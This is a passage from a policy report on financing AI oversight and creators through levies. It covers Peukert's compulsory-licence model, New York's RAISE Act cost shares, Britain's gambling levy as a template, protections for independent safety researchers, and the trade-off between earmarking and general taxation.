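*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study requested by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, makes the most detailed economic case for a compulsory licence. Peukert favours statutory licensing, similar to India's plan, with an independent authority setting the royalty as a percentage of AI revenue. Three months after the study appeared, the Parliament voted for negotiated licences instead.

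Peukert argues that the royalty should pay for new works, because paying for old ones doesn't create any more of them. In the model, AI is worth more to users when developers can train on more of the existing works and when new works replace those that have gone out of date:

value of AI = stock of works × (share available for training)^2.88 × (new works ÷ new works needed)^0.5

The ratio of new works to the number AI needs can't exceed 1. If owners withdraw 2% of works, the value of AI falls by about 6%. If creators produce 21% fewer new works than AI needs, the value falls by about 11%. The 21% figure comes from Unsplash, a photo-sharing site, where photographers whose pictures went into an AI training set cut their uploads by about that much compared with other photographers.

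The royalty has to be just high enough to close this gap. A higher royalty raises prices without improving AI. The table shows yearly results in billions of dollars, with creators' income net of the cost of making the additional works.

| Policy | Total benefit | Consumers | AI companies | Creators | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.3 | About 0 | 0.2 |
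| Negotiated licences, equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| Free use | 79.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Free use unless owners opt out | 73.9 | – | – | – | – |

The best royalty in this simulation is about half of AI sales, though Peukert calls it "modest". AI companies keep $2.3 billion, and creators receive about $2.2 billion, nearly all of which covers the cost of new works. A royalty of half the invented group's $2 billion in local AI revenue would be $1 billion, compared with $60 million under a 3% levy.

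Such a high royalty does little harm in the model because consumers get benefits worth about 40 times what they pay. The royalty roughly doubles the price of AI under the model's price formula, but few people stop using it. The estimate of consumers' benefits comes from an experiment that measured how much money Americans would accept to give up AI. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so doubling the price could drive away more users than the model predicts.

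Other assumptions are also doubtful. AI companies in the model have no computing costs, although the invented group spends half its revenue on computing. Under negotiated licences, creators take about 96% of the income they share with AI companies, which makes negotiation look worse than it probably would be. The cost of a new work, $1.64, is an estimate for recorded songs and is far too low for a novel or a newspaper investigation. Peukert warns that the numbers are illustrations and not policy advice.

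The study's reasoning about errors in setting the royalty is more useful than its totals. If the authority sets the royalty slightly too high, prices rise a little, but if it sets it too low, creators produce too few works and AI itself gets worse. Peukert therefore advises erring on the high side.

Some of the study's evidence also supports Keller. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free, fell markedly after ChatGPT came out. A royalty for copyright owners might do little to bring those volunteers back, and Peukert cites research in which payment weakened volunteers' motivation. Funding the sites that host their work might do more. Peukert would exempt non-commercial research, as Keller would, but would charge a levy if somebody later sold the results.

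### Why providers should pay for oversight

Legislators can give three reasons for charging AI providers for oversight and safety research: providers cause the risk, they benefit from the work, and they can afford to pay.

If providers should pay because they cause the risk, the charge should be higher for riskier activity. Faivre and Cen suggest a base that reflects how much oversight an activity needs, such as the computing power used to train the most capable models. That base would cover a developer that gives away a dangerous model and earns nothing from it, whereas a revenue levy would not. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so it is better suited to deciding who pays than how much they pay.

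British bookmakers pay for horse racing because they benefit from it. Those that make more than £500,000 a year from bets on British races pay 10% of that profit towards racing, horse breeding and veterinary science. The charge raised £108 million last year, according to UK Parliament records. AI providers similarly gain from common standards and trusted tests, which reassure cautious customers. Their sales in a country are a reasonable measure of that gain, so the same argument supports a levy on deployment revenue. The argument is less convincing for research that finds a model unsafe, because the public benefits and the provider loses sales.

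If providers should pay because they can afford to, profit is the natural base. Faivre and Cen think a tax on exceptional profits may suit large models, whose dangers are often hard to trace to a particular use. But such a tax would miss developers that make a loss, however powerful their models, whereas a fee on worldwide group revenue would reach any with sales.

Faivre and Cen treat funding regulators and discouraging harm as separate goals. A levy for funding only has to cover the regulator's costs, not match the damage AI does. They argue that companies can pay for their own compliance, but no single company will fully fund shared work such as technical standards, incident reporting and evaluation tools.

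The sums are small. The National Institute of Standards and Technology asked Congress for $73 million for AI in the 2027 fiscal year, up from at least $55 million the year before. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 200 times the 2027 request. At this scale, any of the bases could raise the money with little effect on prices or investment, so ease of collection matters more than economic efficiency.

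The companies' own spending on safety research is harder to estimate because much of the work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, also improves their products. Voluntary promises can also be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control highly capable AI, but dissolved the team less than a year later.

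### New York's charge on frontier developers

New York has passed a law to make AI developers pay for their own oversight. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

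New York's Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the law "in pro rata shares" among "large frontier developers". The text on the New York State Senate's website defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company can't develop, deploy or operate the model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share.

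The thresholds combine two of the reasons for charging. The compute threshold selects companies whose models may be dangerous, and the revenue threshold selects those that can pay. A company that gave its model away would still owe a share if the rest of its group earned enough.

The clause doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the work costs $10 million a year and five developers have to pay for it. Equal shares would be $2 million each. If the shares were proportional to worldwide AI revenue, a developer that earned $20 billion of the five companies' $200 billion would pay $1 million. The department has broad power to make rules under the Act, so it may settle the question by rule.

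Registration under New York's RAISE Act had opened by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Act's charge covers only the cost of running the law, as the British and EU supervisory fees do, so it won't pay for independent safety research.

### Britain's gambling levy

Since April 2025, gambling companies in Britain have had to pay a levy that funds research into the harm gambling may cause, along with prevention and treatment. Before that, they made yearly contributions to organisations working on gambling harm, under a system the government describes as voluntary.

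The UK's statutory gambling levy uses gross gambling yield as its base, which is the amount a company keeps after paying out winnings. If customers stake £100 and win back £95, the yield is £5, and a 1.1% levy is 5.5 pence. The Gambling Commission, which collects the money, counts only revenue from customers in Great Britain. The rates come from the UK government's publication *Statutory gambling levy*.

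| Type of operator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Land-based casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, adult gaming centres and bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, gaming-machine suppliers and society lotteries | 0.1% |

Lotteries pay on a slightly different base, and the National Lottery is exempt. Operators that would owe less than £10 pay nothing.

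The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, a little more than the £0.1 billion forecast in *Betting and gaming duties* by the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster. About 83% came from online operators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025). Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20%, or about £24 million, to research.

An AI levy could use different rates in the same way. If developers of the most capable models paid 1% and companies that only host other people's models paid 0.2%, the invented group would pay $20 million on its local AI revenue, and a host with $10 million of sales would pay $20,000. However, it is harder for officials to tell a developer from a host than a betting shop from a website, especially when one company both develops and hosts models.

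The Gambling Commission funds its regulation of the industry from fees, which it expects to total £29.9 million for 2026–27, and not from the gambling levy. Because the two charges are separate, a costly investigation by the regulator doesn't reduce the research budget.

### Keeping researchers independent

Researchers who depend on a company for money may avoid questions whose answers would embarrass it. A compulsory levy helps because a company can't stop paying when it dislikes a result. Having someone other than the company choose the projects is just as important.

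In Britain the gambling companies have no say in this. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, runs the research programme. A smaller part of the money, £2.8 million in 2026–27, pays for research by the Gambling Commission. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister says a programme board checks that public bodies spend the levy properly.

AI safety research would need further protection, because researchers often need the company's model as well as its money. A company could refuse access to a critic, or allow it only if the critic let the company review the findings first. Legislators could require companies to give access to researchers the public funder selects, and forbid companies from blocking publication. These rules couldn't remove every conflict of interest, since many safety researchers might hope to work for the same companies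 later.

Some existing funds mix public and company money. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research into keeping AI under control. The project's backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. A compulsory levy would let such a fund continue if those backers withdrew.

A percentage levy creates another conflict, because the research budget grows when the industry sells more. A safety institute that received 1% of AI revenue would lose funding if its findings led to a ban on a popular product. New York's method avoids this because officials start with the cost of the work and then divide it among the companies.

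### What each rate would raise

The AI industry's total revenue has no agreed figure, but the revenue of two companies gives a cautious minimum. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace, and OpenAI's was about $13 billion in 2025. Together that is roughly $80 billion, without Google, Microsoft or any Chinese company. The table applies three rates to this sum and to the invented group's local AI revenue.

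| Levy rate | On $2 billion | On $80 billion | A yearly cost for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 million | $80 million | $73 million requested for AI at the US standards institute |
| 1% | $20 million | $800 million | About $200 million to run the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia |
| 3% | $60 million | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion for creators and administration in Peukert's simulation |

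A very low levy can therefore fund oversight, even in one country. If Americans accounted for 40% of the $80 billion, a levy of about 0.23% on American sales would cover the whole $73 million. A country with a tenth of the market would get $8 million from a 0.1% levy, which might pay for a small institute.

Payments to creators need a much higher rate. Raising the $2.4 billion in the last row took half of AI sales in Peukert's simulation because the study counted only about $2.3 billion of American consumer spending before the royalty. That $2.4 billion is 3% of $80 billion, but the $80 billion includes sales to businesses and sales outside the United States. A worldwide estimate would also have to include creators in other countries.

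Public AI would be the hardest purpose to fund this way. The invented group spends $1 billion a year on computing just to serve its customers in the levying country. The $60 million raised by a 3% levy would buy 6% of that computing, if none of it were spent on training a model.

### Earmarking or general taxation

Earmarking makes the money more likely to reach its purpose. Faivre and Cen point out that a government can spend the proceeds on anything unless the law reserves them. They cite California's 2016 tobacco tax increase, part of which goes to teaching schoolchildren about the dangers of tobacco. Voters may also accept a new charge more readily if they know what it will fund, and researchers can plan multi-year projects without waiting for each annual budget.

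The amount a revenue levy raises depends on the industry's sales, not on the cost of the work it funds. If AI revenue fell from $80 billion to $40 billion, a 1% levy would raise $400 million less, perhaps when failing companies were neglecting safety. If revenue tripled instead, the fund would have $2.4 billion to spend, whether or not there were enough good projects. The gambling levy has a steadier base. *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026* (Dawson, 2026) reports 4.4% growth in total gambling yield, though that figure includes the National Lottery, which is exempt from the levy.

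Legislators can make the income steadier. The gambling levy applies to the previous year's yield, so officials have some warning before income falls. An AI fund could also save part of its income in good years. Neither would help for long if companies moved their sales out of the base, as American telephone companies have done with the Universal Service Fund.

Earmarked money may also replace existing funding instead of adding to it. If a levy raised $40 million for oversight and Congress then cut the standards institute's AI budget from $55 million to $15 million, total funding for oversight would not increase. The law could require Congress to maintain its earlier spending, but a later Congress could repeal that rule.

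Supporters of general taxation can argue that safety research protects everyone, including people who never use AI, so everyone should contribute. General taxes also have the broad base that the ITIF wants for the Universal Service Fund. Legislators can move unreserved money when needs change, which Faivre and Cen count as an advantage. But oversight has to compete for money every year, and taxpayers bear costs that AI companies create.

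A government can also tax an industry for its general budget and earmark the revenue from a smaller charge. The UK government (2025) expects its latest increases in gambling duties to raise more than £1 billion a year for the public finances, over eight times as much as the gambling levy.
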